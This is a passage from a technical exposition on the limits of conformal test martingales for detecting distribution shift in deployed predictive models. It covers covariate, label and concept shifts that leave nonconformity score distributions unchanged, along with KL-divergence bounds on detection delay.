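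Dewolf and colleagues also measured the effect of uneven noise in a simulation where the standard deviation of the label was always a tenth of its mean. They set a threshold that about 10% of all scores should exceed and divided the examples into three equal groups by noise level. With the absolute residual as the score, 4.9% of scores exceeded the threshold in the quietest group and 14.4% in the noisiest. With the residual divided by the true noise level, the shares were 9.5% and 10.2%. A monitor could therefore detect a move from one group to another using the absolute residual, but dividing by the noise level would remove almost all of the difference it relies on.

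### When the model is wrong

So far, the model's predictions of the average label and the noise level have been exactly right at every input. A real model is more accurate for some inputs than for others, so a conformal martingale can detect some covariate shifts that it would miss with a perfect model.

The move to (20, 10), which is undetectable under the correct model, becomes detectable if the model predicts 0.4x instead of 0.5x. On the old data this error is barely noticeable, since it raises the variance of the residuals only from 0.75 to 0.76. At the new average input of 20, however, the model predicts 8 while the average label is 10. The residuals therefore shift by 2, or about 2.3 standard deviations, and the average p-value is about 0.10 at first. The move to (2, 2) under the correct model gives an average p-value of 0.33, so it is now harder to detect than the move to (20, 10).

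A smaller move along the line can remain practically undetectable despite the error. If the means move only to (1, 0.5), the residuals are off by 0.1 and the average p-value falls from 0.5 to 0.498. Large moves are also practically undetectable if the model is very accurate. A slope estimated from 10,000 old examples is typically off by about 0.009. At an input of 20, this shifts the residuals by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the average p-value is still about 0.494.

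A model can be badly wrong and still leave every covariate shift undetectable, provided that its errors are equally large everywhere relative to the noise. If the noise is constant and the model predicts 1 too much everywhere, every residual moves by the same amount, so the residual still has the same distribution at every input. Dewolf and colleagues show that the scaled residual keeps the same distribution at every input even if the model overestimates the noise by any constant factor and also misses the average label by a constant multiple of the local noise level.

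Errors in the estimated noise level can also reverse which score detects a shift. In their synthetic experiments, Dewolf and colleagues noticed that most methods estimated the noise roughly correctly in noisy regions but greatly overestimated it in quiet ones. They then built a noise estimate with this error and used it to divide the examples into three groups. In the group with the lowest estimates, 11.4% of scaled residuals exceeded the threshold, compared with 6.9% in the group with the highest, because many examples in the latter group were quiet. With the absolute residual, the share was 9.5% in all three groups. A shift between these groups would therefore have changed the scaled residuals but not the share of large absolute residuals, the opposite of the result with the true noise level.

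On six public data sets, Dewolf and colleagues found that the share of labels inside the prediction intervals often differed widely between groups with low and high estimated noise, even when the scores were scaled residuals. The direction of the difference varied across data sets and models. This suggests that real scores are seldom pivotal and that many real covariate shifts change the scores' distribution, though the change may sometimes be too small to raise an alarm quickly.

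A conformal martingale can raise an alarm even when only the distribution of the inputs changes. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) monitored a neural network on data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an American survey of health care use and spending. After 500 test examples, they changed the sampling so that some kinds of input became more common, while the relation between input and label stayed the same. A standard conformal martingale raised an alarm, although the prediction intervals contained the true label more often than before. In a test on photographs, slightly changing the brightness of fewer than half of the images also triggered an alarm.

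Prinster and colleagues regard such alarms as unnecessary. In their hypothetical example, a hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, begins to receive younger patients with lower and less variable risk. The residuals shrink, and a standard martingale can raise an alarm even though the predictions have improved. Their method estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and weights old examples accordingly in the p-value. If the estimate is right, the p-values are again uniform after a covariate shift, so by design the method does not detect a shift that the score alone would reveal. They run a second martingale on the inputs alone to detect the shift itself.

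### Monitoring without labels

Labels often arrive late or not at all, so an operator may want a score that needs only the input. For a classifier, one such score is 1 minus the highest probability it assigns to any class. If the highest probability for an image is 97%, the image scores 0.03.

This score is not pivotal, because the input determines it completely. A covariate shift is hidden only if the share of inputs at each confidence level stays the same, as the shares of the two scores did in the clinic.

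Hallberg Szabadváry showed in October 2026 that a stream of handwritten letters can give a digit classifier almost the same distribution of top confidence as a stream of handwritten digits, and that a conformal martingale then raises no alarm. Letters in their natural mix were easy to detect, so the result shows that such a shift is possible, but not that an ordinary change of images is likely to go undetected.

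If a classifier has two classes and its probabilities are correct, waiting for the labels would not help to detect a covariate shift. Suppose the score is 1 minus the probability assigned to the true class. Of the examples with a top confidence of 90%, nine in ten then score 0.1 and one in ten scores 0.9, so the distribution of top confidence determines the distribution of this score. The reverse also holds, because we can calculate how many examples had a top confidence of 90% from the number that score 0.1. A covariate shift that leaves one of these distributions unchanged therefore leaves the other unchanged too.

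## Symmetric swaps between classes

A label shift changes the proportions of the classes, so a conformal martingale can detect it only if the classes have different score distributions. If a classifier treats two classes symmetrically, their scores have the same distribution, and their proportions can change by any amount without changing the distribution of the p-values.

### Mirrored classes

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) uses two such classes to illustrate a label shift that does little harm to a classifier. The first coordinate of the input is normally distributed with variance 1, with mean −2 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. The second coordinate does not help separate the classes. The share of class 1 then falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

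Suppose the classifier gives class 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), which is correct if the classes are equally common. The score is 1 minus the probability given to the true label. At x = 1, class 1 has a probability of 98.2%, so an example there with label 1 scores 0.018. An example at x = −1 with label 0 also scores 0.018.

Let d be the signed distance from an input to the boundary at 0, counted as positive on the side of the true class. It equals x in class 1 and −x in class 0, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(4d)) in both. Since x is normal with variance 1 and has mean 2 in class 1 and −2 in class 0, d is normal with mean 2 and variance 1 in both classes. The scores therefore have the same distribution in both classes, and changing the class proportions cannot alter it. The classifier is right whenever d is positive, which has probability 97.7% in either class, so its accuracy also stays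 the same.

The shift is hidden for any classifier that gives class 1 the same probability at x as it gives class 0 at −x, even if the classifier is badly overconfident.

The p-values also stay uniform whatever the order of the labels, even if all of class 1 arrives before all of class 0, as long as the inputs are independent given their labels. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, describes a handwritten letter in which the images of each character may be exchangeable among themselves, although the text is not, since "q" is almost always followed by "u". If every character had the same score distribution, a conformal martingale would not detect that the text isn't exchangeable.

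The shift can cause harm even though accuracy stays constant. The share of the classifier's class 1 predictions that are wrong rises from 1.0% to 5.2%, so if class 1 is a disease, a positive result becomes about five times as likely to be false. Unlike a covariate shift, this shift changes the distribution of the label given the input. At x = 0, for example, the true probability of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%, while the classifier still gives 50%.

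The best classifier for a class 1 share of 0.7 would be asymmetric, favouring class 1 by placing its boundary at −0.21. This would give d a mean of 2.21 in class 1 and 1.79 in class 0. The same label shift would then lower the classifier's accuracy from about 98% to 97%, and the average new p-value would be about 0.45 after a long history. A gambler who knew both score distributions would gain only about 0.014 nats per example, so raising the capital from 1 to 100 would take about 330 examples.

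### Classes that exchange difficulty

A shift can also go undetected when the inputs change within each class, if the effects on the scores cancel. For example, an easy class and a hard class might be equally common, with scores uniform between 0 and 1 in the easy class and between 0 and 1.25 in the hard class. (Dividing all the scores by 1.25 would keep them within the range of a score defined as 1 minus a probability, without changing their ranks.) Prediction sets that include every label scoring at most 1 then contain the true label for 100% of the easy class and 80% of the hard class, so marginal coverage is 90%.

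Now the classes exchange difficulty. One disease might mutate and produce vaguer symptoms, for example, while a new laboratory test makes the other easier to recognise. The class with 100% coverage drops to 80%, and the other rises to 100%. The pooled scores are still an even mixture of the same two uniform distributions, so the p-values stay uniform. Among 1,000 patients, the prediction sets miss about 100 diagnoses before the exchange and about 100 after it, but they are now all of the other disease. (A separate martingale for each class would expose the exchange.)

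The shift is just as hidden when the exchange is partial. If a tenth of each class starts to score like the other class, coverage for the two classes becomes 98% and 82%.

Real shifts can also redistribute difficulty among classes. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, used photographs to set thresholds for three image classifiers, then tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Marginal coverage was about 86%, against a target of 90%, but 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had none. A class's accuracy, coverage and confidence on photographs gave little indication of whether it would have low coverage on sketches, with rank correlations of 0.06 to 0.19.

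That shift was detectable because the share of scores above the threshold rose from about 10% to 14%. After a long history, a gambler who bet only on this increase would gain about 0.008 nats per sketch and reach a capital of 100 in roughly 575 sketches, which is a small part of a test set with 50 sketches per class. When Sharma and Dutta applied a method that realigns the scores using unlabelled sketches, marginal coverage returned to 89–90%, but coverage for the worst class was still zero.

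### The condition on shares and scores

As Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, point out, marginal coverage is the average of the coverage in each class, weighted by how common the classes are. The same averaging at every possible threshold gives the general condition for a hidden shift. Let π_k be the share of class k before the change and F_k(s) the probability that an example of this class scores at most s. Let π′_k and F′_k(s) be the same quantities afterwards. For independent examples and a fixed score, the shift is hidden exactly when

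π_1F_1(s) + … + π_KF_K(s) = π′_1F′_1(s) + … + π′_KF′_K(s)

for every s, where K is the number of classes.

In a pure label shift, the score distribution within each class stays the same. With two classes, one class's share rises by as much as the other's falls, so the shift is hidden only if F_1 and F_2 are equal, as they are for the mirrored classes. With three or more classes, a label shift can be hidden even if no two classes have the same score distribution. Suppose the scores of class A are uniform between 0 and 0.5, those of B between 0.5 and 1, and those of C between 0 and 1. An even mixture of A and B then has the same score distribution as C, so a change from 30% A, 30% B and 40% C to 10% A, 10% B and 80% C is hidden.

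Hidden label shifts always exist if there are more classes than possible scores and every class occurs. For instance, a score that records only whether the prediction was right has two values. With three classes, their shares can therefore change in some way that leaves the overall accuracy, and hence the score distribution, unchanged.

If two classes exchange score distributions while their shares of the data stay fixed, the shift is hidden only if the classes are equally common or had the same score distribution to begin with. Suppose the hard class in the example above makes up 30% of the data. Before the exchange, 6% of all scores exceed 1, and afterwards 14% do. A gambler with a long history could detect this in about 110 examples. The exchange would be hidden if the classes also swapped shares, so that the newly hard class made up 30% of the data.

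The condition also limits how much coverage a single class can lose. If marginal coverage is 90%, the uncovered examples make up 10% of the data, and a hidden shift can concentrate them all in one class. Coverage can then fall to 80% in a class that makes up half of the data, to 50% in one that makes up a fifth, and to zero in one that makes up a tenth or less.

Vovk found that the evidence of a label shift in the US Postal Service digits depended strongly on the score. To isolate the label shift, Vovk replaced each digit's score with the average score of its class. The capital ended above 10^18 when the score was the nearest-neighbour ratio described earlier, inverted to divide the distance to a different digit by the distance to the same digit. Squaring the distance to the same digit weakened the evidence of a label shift but strengthened the evidence, from a separate test, that the digits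 themselves had changed.

### Swaps that change the scores

Exchanging labels is different from exchanging the proportions or the difficulty of the classes. In the mirrored example, the label shift in effect replaces some label-1 examples at x with label-0 examples at −x, which have the same scores. If only the label changes, the input stays on the same side of the boundary. At x = 2, changing the label from 1 to 0 raises the score from 0.0003 to 0.9997.

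Suppose a database starts to record the two labels in reverse. The share of scores above 0.5 jumps from 2.3% to 97.7%, and the new p-values, computed against a long history, average about 0.002. Under the bet 0.5 p^(−1/2), a p-value of 0.002 multiplies the capital by about 11, so two of them raise it from 1 to more than 100. Even if the database reverses only 5% of the labels at random, the share of scores above 0.5 triples to 7%. A gambler who bets only on this share needs about 140 examples to reach a capital of 100.

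Hallberg Szabadváry warned in January 2026 that even the best score for prediction may miss "semantic inversions" if the examples keep their scores. Reversing the labels of confidently classified inputs turns very low scores into very high ones, so it does not meet this condition.

A shift in one class without a compensating change in the other is usually detectable too. *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, a worked example for the MAPIE software package, monitors a two-class model on simulated data. Partway through the stream, one feature increases by 3 for every example of class 1, while class 0 does not change. With the alarm set at a capital of 20, one betting scheme detected the change after about 190 further examples and another after about 410.

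### Weak evidence in an early simulation

Podkopaev and Ramdas also reported a simulation in which conformal martingales often missed a harmful label shift. The two classes were centred at −1 and 1, so they overlapped more than in the mirrored example, and the share of class 1 rose from 0.25 to 0.75. This lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 87% to 74%. Each of the 50 runs began with 100 examples from before the change, but only a small fraction of the runs led to an alarm.

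This shift was detectable because the classifier was not symmetric. It was optimal for a class 1 share of 0.25, so its boundary lay at 0.55 instead of 0, and it correctly classified 94% of class 0 but only 67% of class 1. Correct predictions scored 0 and errors scored the probability given to the wrong label, so the shift raised the share of scores above 0 from 13% to 26%. With a long history, a gambler who knew both score distributions could gain about 0.066 nats per example and raise their capital from 1 to 100 in about 70 examples.

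With only 100 old examples, there is much less evidence, because only those examples distinguish the stream from one of new data alone. Each contributes at most 0.054 nats on average, the KL divergence of the old score distribution from the new one. The average log capital therefore cannot exceed about 5.4, however long the stream runs and whatever the betting scheme. A capital of 100 corresponds to a log capital of 4.6. Podkopaev and Ramdas used a general mixture of bets on small p-values, which would normally capture only part of this evidence.

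A symmetric classifier would have been 84% accurate both before and after the change, and its nonconformity scores would have kept exactly the same distribution, so the martingale could not have detected the shift. Adapting the classifier to the old class share raised its accuracy by 3 percentage points before the change and lowered it by 10 points afterwards, but it also made the shift detectable.

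The newer restarted method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, when used with learned scores, detects a late change with a delay of about log T divided by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old, where T is the number of examples before the change. If the score is fixed, the delay depends instead on the divergence between the score distributions, which is zero for a hidden shift, so the method cannot detect it.

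In another 50 runs, called a cold start, Podkopaev and Ramdas drew every example with a class share of 0.75. The stream differed from the training data but did not change over time, so its examples were exchangeable and the martingales correctly did not grow. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) instead compare each new score with a fixed reference sample, so they can test for a shift at the start. But their test also uses only a one-dimensional score, so it would not detect the label shift between the mirrored classes.

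The difference between a change within the stream and a difference from the training data also explains the results for slow drifts in class share. Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the share of class 1 by 0.05 after every 75 examples, from 0.1 to 0.45 in a drift they called benign and from 0.5 to 0.85 in one they called harmful. The martingales behaved similarly in both, and accuracy fell by about 9 points in each, from about 91% to 82% in the benign drift and from 81% to 71% in the harmful one. The martingales consistently detected only a faster drift from 0.1 to 0.9, in which accuracy fell by 21 points. To separate harmful from benign shifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed tracking a chosen loss and comparing it with its level on pre-deployment data.

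## Changes in the relation between input and label that preserve the score

Most nonconformity scores give the same value to several labels. If a concept shift only replaces labels with others that get the same score, the score distribution doesn't change and a conformal martingale cannot detect the shift. In the cases below, the score is fixed, the examples are independent and, unless stated otherwise, the shift changes only the distribution of the labels given the inputs.

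### Errors that change direction

Suppose a model predicts that a delivery x will take m(x) minutes. Every delivery takes longer than predicted by a random amount E, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the true time is Y = m(x) + E. The firm then changes its routes, and every delivery takes less time than predicted, so Y = m(x) − E. The absolute residual |Y − m(x)| equals E in both cases. Its distribution therefore doesn't change and the p-values stay uniform, although the mean error has gone from +1 to −1.

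The absolute residual keeps only the size of the error, while the signed residual Y − m(x) also keeps its direction. With the signed residual as the score, all old scores are positive and all new ones negative. After a long history, the new p-values therefore lie close to 1, and a martingale that bets everything on p-values above 1/2 exceeds 100 after seven deliveries.

This example requires a model that is wrong by a minute on average, and most training methods would remove such an error. If the model predicted m(x) + 1, the absolute residual would be |E − 1| before the change and E + 1 after it. All new scores would exceed 1, compared with 13.5% of the old ones. A gambler betting only on scores above 1 would multiply the capital by about 7.4 per delivery and pass 100 after three deliveries.

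A conformal martingale that uses absolute residuals as scores can miss a change in the sign of the errors, even if the model was unbiased before the change. If the residuals first follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then keep their sizes but are always positive, the mean error rises from 0 to 0.80 while the distribution of the absolute residuals stays the same.

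A result in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) helps explain when such a shift can make the best model no longer the best. Suppose the score is the loss that the model minimises, and the model was the best available before the shift. If another model is now better and the lowest achievable loss has not fallen, the old model's average loss must have risen, which changes the score distribution. A hidden shift can therefore make another model better only if the lowest achievable loss falls. It does fall here, since adding 0.67 to every prediction would now reduce the average absolute error from 0.80 to 0.47. The monitor does not detect the shift, so the operator misses this improvement, but the model's errors are no larger than before.

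In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.8, the score reflects neither the sign of the residual nor the distribution of the inputs, and Hallberg Szabadváry constructs shifts that exploit both gaps. The input and label start with mean 0 and variance 1, and in one case the target distribution has means 9 and −2. At an input of 9 the model predicts 7.2, so the target's labels lie far below the predictions, and a shift to the target itself drove the martingale's capital above 10^308. The hidden version takes the inputs and the signs of the residuals from the target but draws the sizes of the residuals from the old distribution. About 98% of the residuals are then negative and the labels lie 0.48 below the predictions on average, but the martingale raised no alarm.

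### Regions that exchange noise levels

Suppose now that half of the deliveries go to a city and half to the countryside. The errors are normal with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 1 minute in the city and 3 minutes in the countryside. Roadworks then make city trips more variable while a new road makes country trips less variable, and the two standard deviations swap. The pooled absolute residuals are still an even mixture of the same two distributions, so the martingale cannot detect the shift.

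Among deliveries with an absolute residual of 3 minutes, about 5% were in the city before the exchange and 95% after it. The scores show how often errors of this size occur, but not where. Using the signed residual as the score wouldn't reveal the change either, because the pooled signed errors also keep their distribution.

Here regions of the input exchange difficulty, just as the two classes did. Vovk notes that p-values computed separately for each class work just as well for any other finite grouping of the examples, such as by sex. Grouping by region would expose the exchange, but the operator would have to choose the regions before the change.

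### Labels with equal predicted probability

Suppose a classifier gives every patient probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three diagnoses, and that these are correct. If the score is 1 minus the probability given to the true label, the first diagnosis scores 0.4 and the other two score 0.8. Now suppose every patient who would have had the second diagnosis has the third instead, perhaps because one virus has displaced another. The scores are still 0.4 for 60% of patients and 0.8 for 40%, because the score depends only on the probability given to the true label, which is the same for the second and third diagnoses.

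Vovk's two martingales, one for changes within classes and one for changes in their shares, would also miss this shift. Within each class, all scores are equal before and after the shift. The test for class shares uses the average score of each class, which is 0.8 for both the second and third diagnoses. A score that gave each label its own number would reveal the change in shares.

Even that fails if the second diagnosis becomes the third for half of the patients and the third becomes the second for the other half. This changes which patients have which diagnosis, but each diagnosis and each kind of patient stays as common as before.

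Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, recommend this score for detecting drift because it can change while the error rate stays constant. For example, if the predicted probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, replacing the second label with the third would leave the error rate at 40% but raise the share of examples scoring 0.9 from 10% to 40%. A gambler with a long history could detect this in about eight examples. Lu and colleagues also prove that if the histogram of scores stays the same, with all misclassified examples in a bin of their own, so does the error rate. The score is therefore at least as informative as the error rate, but neither changes when a label is replaced by one with the same predicted probability.

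### The rearrangement rule

As in the clinic, all these shifts move probability only among examples with the same score. To state the rule exactly, let r(x, y) be the factor by which a shift changes the probability of the example (x, y). The shift is hidden exactly when

E[r(X, Y) | score = s] = 1

for every score s that occurs, where the average is over the old distribution. For the three diagnoses, r is 0 for the second and 2 for the third. These were equally common among the patients who scored 0.8, so the average is 1. (If a shift produces examples that were impossible before, r does not exist for them, but the principle is the same: the total probability at each score must not change.)

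If the inputs also keep their distribution, r must average 1 over the labels at each input as well. When errors change direction or labels of equal probability swap places, the score distribution stays the same at every input, so these changes preserve the overall distribution however common each kind of input is. When regions exchange noise levels, the score distribution changes at every input and stays the same only when averaged over all inputs. That average depends on how common each region is, so the exchange would be visible in the scores if the city made up 60% of deliveries.

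The first possibility cannot occur if the score gives every label at an input a different value. The signed residual does this. So does 1 minus the probability of the true label when there are only two classes, except at inputs where both have a probability of 50%. With these scores, a concept shift can be hidden only if changes at some inputs offset changes at others.

### How exact the balance must be

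Suppose the city's standard deviation rises from 1 to 3 minutes, but the countryside's falls from 3 to 1.2 minutes instead of 1. The share of absolute residuals below 1 minute then drops from 47.2% to 42.8%, so the score distribution has changed and the shift is no longer hidden.

The change is still hard to detect. The KL divergence of the new score distribution from the old is about 0.0053 nats, so even a gambler who knew both distributions and had a long history would need about 870 deliveries to raise the capital from 1 to 100. In the city alone, the same gambler would gain 2.9 nats per delivery and need about two deliveries. The number of deliveries needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the mismatch. If the countryside's standard deviation were 1.1, the gambler would need about 3,100 deliveries, and if it were 1.01, about 280,000.

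Better betting cannot remove this dependence. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* proves that, even when both distributions are known, every detector with a false-alarm probability of at most α has, for some change times between t and 2t, an expected delay at least of order ln(t/α) divided by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. Computed with the divergence between the score distributions, the benchmark of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas implies that a change after 10,000 deliveries to 3 and 1.2 minutes would take about 1,700 more deliveries to detect.

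Even a small change in classification scores can sometimes be easy to detect, because ranks depend on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them. Suppose the model gives every patient probabilities of 0.6, 0.205 and 0.195 for three diagnoses. If the third diagnosis replaces the second, those patients' scores rise only from 0.795 to 0.805. But the share of patients with the highest score rises from 19.5% to 40%, which a gambler could detect in about 16 examples.

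This sensitivity largely disappears if the model's output varies between patients. Suppose the second and third probabilities are a + 0.005 and a − 0.005, where a is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 across patients, and the first diagnosis gets the remaining probability. The replacement again raises each affected score by 0.01, but other patients have scores between the old and new values, so the gambler now needs about 260 examples.

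### How common exact balance is

Hidden shifts are possible whenever different examples share a score, but they may be rare for scores based on flexible models, as Hallberg Szabadváry suggests.

One argument that such shifts are rare comes from a theorem of Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford, which *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2025) restates. The theorem implies that if two distributions of points in space differ, and the moments of one of them do not grow too fast, their projections onto a line agree only for a set of directions with measure zero. Normal distributions and bounded data meet the moment condition. The signed residual of a linear model is such a projection, so if the model's coefficients were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that the residual would exactly hide a given shift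 meeting this condition would be zero.

In practice, however, the coefficients are fitted to the data, which can produce a score whose distribution a shift does not change. In the January example, the means moved to (20, 10), and the only linear score that does not reveal this move, up to scaling, is y − x/2, the residual of a correct model. The theorem also does not cover absolute residuals. If every data point (x, y) becomes (−x, −y), every linear score without an intercept only changes sign, so its absolute value stays the same whatever the coefficients.

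The changes can therefore plausibly cancel and leave the score distribution exactly the same when the score has a symmetry that the shift respects. Cancellation is unlikely when it depends on a numerical coincidence, such as two noise levels being swapped, and a finer score makes such a coincidence less likely. If the score records only whether a prediction was right, the shift stays hidden as long as the error rate stays the same, but with a continuous score the whole score distribution must stay the same.

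Flexible models can still produce coarse scores. If each of the 100 trees in a random forest votes for one class, the predicted probabilities are multiples of 0.01, so two unlikely labels will often have the same probability. In their experiment with white and red wines, Vovk and colleagues tried a similarly coarse score, the share of a forest's 100 trees whose prediction was at most the true quality. This score is the same for every label above the highest prediction. With it, the median detection delay was 199 red wines, compared with 70 for the signed error of the same kind of forest.

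Dropping the sign of the errors also nearly hid a natural shift in the wine data. With support vector regression, the median delay was 156 red wines for the signed error and 720 for the absolute error. With the absolute error, at least about a quarter of the 1,000 simulations ended without an alarm after 1,000 red wines. Such scores are still in use. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) monitors the same change of wines with the absolute error of a linear regression.

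The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) concludes that methods based on a model's loss are in general unsuitable for monitoring, because they cannot detect drift that leaves the loss unchanged. It argues that such drift is possible but does not measure how often it occurs. Hallberg Szabadváry's experiment with letters does not measure this either, because for each digit the procedure deliberately picked one at random from the five letters with the closest scores. Someone who knows the nonconformity score and has enough images to choose from can therefore keep the score distribution nearly unchanged without altering any image.

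## How much of a shift a score conceals

A shift can change the score distribution and still take a long time to detect. When the noise in the countryside fell to 1.2 minutes instead of 1, the score distribution changed, but a gambler still needed about 870 deliveries to detect it. The KL divergence measures the shift in the data and the shift in the scores in the same unit, so we can calculate how much of the shift the score conceals.

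The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is the average log likelihood ratio over examples drawn from the new distribution. An example's likelihood ratio is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one.

### What the score loses

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the divergence between the score distributions never exceeds the divergence between the data distributions. They assume that the data divergence is finite and that the new data distribution produces nothing that was impossible under the old one.

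Suppose the clinic's mix changes from 40% A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D to 10% A, 40% B, 10% C and 40% D. The divergence between the two mixes is 0.46 nats per patient. The monitor receives only the scores, which are 0.2 for A and B and 0.9 for C and D, so it registers only that the share of high scores has risen from 30% to 50%. The divergence between the score distributions is 0.09 nats per patient, about a fifth of the divergence between the mixes.

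The loss comes from averaging likelihood ratios. Type C has become half as common and type D four times as common. Among the old patients who scored 0.9, C was twice as common as D, so the average likelihood ratio at this score is (2 × 0.5 + 4)/3, or 1.67. The share of patients with this score has grown by the same factor, from 30% to 50%. In general, the likelihood ratio of a score is the average likelihood ratio of the old examples with that score. Because the function x log x is convex, replacing different ratios by their average always lowers the divergence. If the average is 1 at every score, as the rearrangement rule requires, the divergence between the score distributions is zero and the shift is hidden.

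The two divergences are equal exactly when all examples with the same score have the same likelihood ratio. A one-to-one score, such as the interleaved digits, meets this condition for every shift, while other scores meet it only for particular shifts.

### From divergence to delay

The detection delay depends on how far the capital has to grow and how fast it can grow. After a long history, the divergence between the score distributions limits the growth rate.

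In the restarted method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the gamblers who start at successive steps share the initial capital, so later ones receive very little. With the shares that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use by default, a gambler who starts just after a change at time T receives about 1/(T (log T)²). To raise an alarm at a capital of 1/α, this gambler needs about

(log T + 2 log log T + log(1/α)) / KL

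examples. For very late changes the first term dominates, which gives the delay of about log T/KL. The other terms still matter at realistic sizes. With T = 10,000 and α = 1%, the three terms are 9.2, 4.4 and 4.6, a total of 18.3 nats. In the clinic, that would take about 40 patients at 0.46 nats each, but about 210 at the 0.09 nats that the scores retain.

No detector can do much better for late changes. Suppose the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream is at most 1%, and divide the 10,000 steps after step 10,000 into 100 windows of 100 steps. The chances of a false alarm in these windows sum to at most 1%, so at least one window has a chance of at most 1 in 10,000. If the change occurs at the start of that window, the likelihood ratio of the 100 new examples is typically about e^(100 × KL), and the change can multiply the chance of an alarm in the window by at most roughly this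 factor. Reliable detection within 100 steps therefore requires e^(100 × KL) to reach about 10,000, which means a KL divergence of at least about 0.09 nats.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas turn this argument into a proof that log T/KL is the shortest possible delay to first order. If a detector uses only the scores and the shift is hidden, the factor is e^0 = 1, and the chance of an alarm in the window stays at 1 in 10,000.

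### The Gaussian example in nats

The example with two normal variables and a correlation of 1/2 shows that the size of a shift reveals little about how much of it is visible in the scores. If two normal distributions have the same variances and correlation, the divergence between them is the sum of a part from the inputs and a part from the residuals y − x/2. The inputs have a variance of 1, so they contribute half the square of the change in their mean. The residuals have a variance of 3/4, so they contribute the square of the change in their mean, divided by 1.5. The score is the absolute residual, so it keeps only the residual's size.

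| New means of X and Y | Total (nats) | In the inputs (hidden) | In the sign of the residual (hidden) | In the size of the residual (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10) | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2.667 | 2 | 0.404 | 0.263 |
| (0, 1) | 0.667 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.263 |
| (22, 12) | 242.667 | 242 | 0.404 | 0.263 |

The move to (20, 10) is 75 times as large as the move to (2, 2), but it doesn't change the score's distribution at all. The last three moves range from less than 1 nat to more than 240 nats, but the score retains 0.263 nats of each.

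To calculate the visible part, let δ be the change in the mean residual, in standard deviations. For the last three moves, δ is 1/√0.75, or about 1.15. The absolute residual r, in the same unit, follows a folded normal distribution, and the likelihood ratio at r is e^(−δ²/2) cosh(δr). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the new examples gives 0.263.

The other 0.404 nats are in the sign of the residual. Before the change, a residual of any size was equally likely to be positive or negative. After the change, a residual of size r is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2δr)), as Hallberg Szabadváry derives for a similar example. This probability is about 91% for a residual of one standard deviation.

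Dropping the sign of the residual loses at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per example, because the sign was equally likely to be positive or negative before the change. This matters little for large changes. If the mean residual moves by 3 standard deviations, the absolute residual retains 3.8 of 4.5 nats. For small changes, almost all the information is lost. If the mean moves by a small number δ of standard deviations, the signed residual carries δ²/2 nats per example and the absolute residual only about δ⁴/4. When δ is 0.1, these are 0.005 and 0.000025 nats. With a long history, a gambler would then need about 920 examples to reach a capital of 100 with the signed residual and about 180,000 with the absolute residual.

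These rates hold only while new scores make up a small part of the pool. At a constant 0.263 nats per example, the 10,000 new examples in the simulated move to (2, 2) would have raised the capital to about 10^1,140. But half of the pool was new by the end of the simulation, so even a gambler who knew both score distributions and the time of the change could typically reach at most about 10^460. The Simple Jumper, which used neither the distributions nor the time of the change, ended above 10^255.

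### The closest hidden shift

Hallberg Szabadváry's October paper splits a shift into the same two kinds of information, but measures the divergence in the opposite direction, of the old distribution from the new. The average is then over old examples instead of new ones. Let p(z) and t(z) be the probabilities, or densities, of an example z before and after the change, and let p_S and t_S be those of its score. The chain rule for KL divergence states that

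KL(p‖t) = KL(p_S‖t_S) + average of KL(p_α‖t_α),

where KL(p‖t) is the divergence of p from t, p_α and t_α are the old and new distributions among examples with score α, and the average is over the old scores. The term KL(p_S‖t_S) is the visible part. The remaining term is the hidden part, which measures how the examples with each score have changed among themselves.

In the clinic, the total in this direction is 0.468 nats, of which 0.082 are visible and 0.386 are hidden. The chain rule also holds in the direction that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use, where 0.087 of the 0.462 nats are visible.

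The visible part has a second meaning. Suppose someone wants the clinic's patients to resemble the new mix as closely as possible without any change in the score distribution. Among all distributions in the hidden class of p, the closest to t, in the sense of the smallest divergence from t, is

q*(z) = t(z) × p_S(A(z)) / t_S(A(z)),

where A(z) is the score of z. This distribution takes the share of each score from the old distribution and the mix of examples within each score from the new one. In the clinic, A and B must again make up 70% of patients, and C and D 30%. The new mix has four B patients for every A and four D patients for every C. The closest hidden distribution is therefore 14% A, 56% B, 6% C and 24% D.

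The result follows in one step from the chain rule. Every distribution in the hidden class has the score distribution p_S, so the first term in its divergence from t is always KL(p_S‖t_S). The other term reaches its minimum, zero, when the mix within each score is the same as in t. The visible part of a shift therefore equals the distance from the new distribution to the nearest distribution that a conformal martingale cannot distinguish from the old one.

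One can produce such a stream by discarding examples. With patients drawn from the new mix, one would keep everyone who scores 0.2 and a random three in seven of those who score 0.9. The letters experiment approximated this, with ordinary letters as the new distribution. It could work only because, for almost any digit, some letters had a similar top confidence. If the new distribution lacks examples with a score that used to be common, KL(p_S‖t_S) is infinite and there is no closest hidden distribution.

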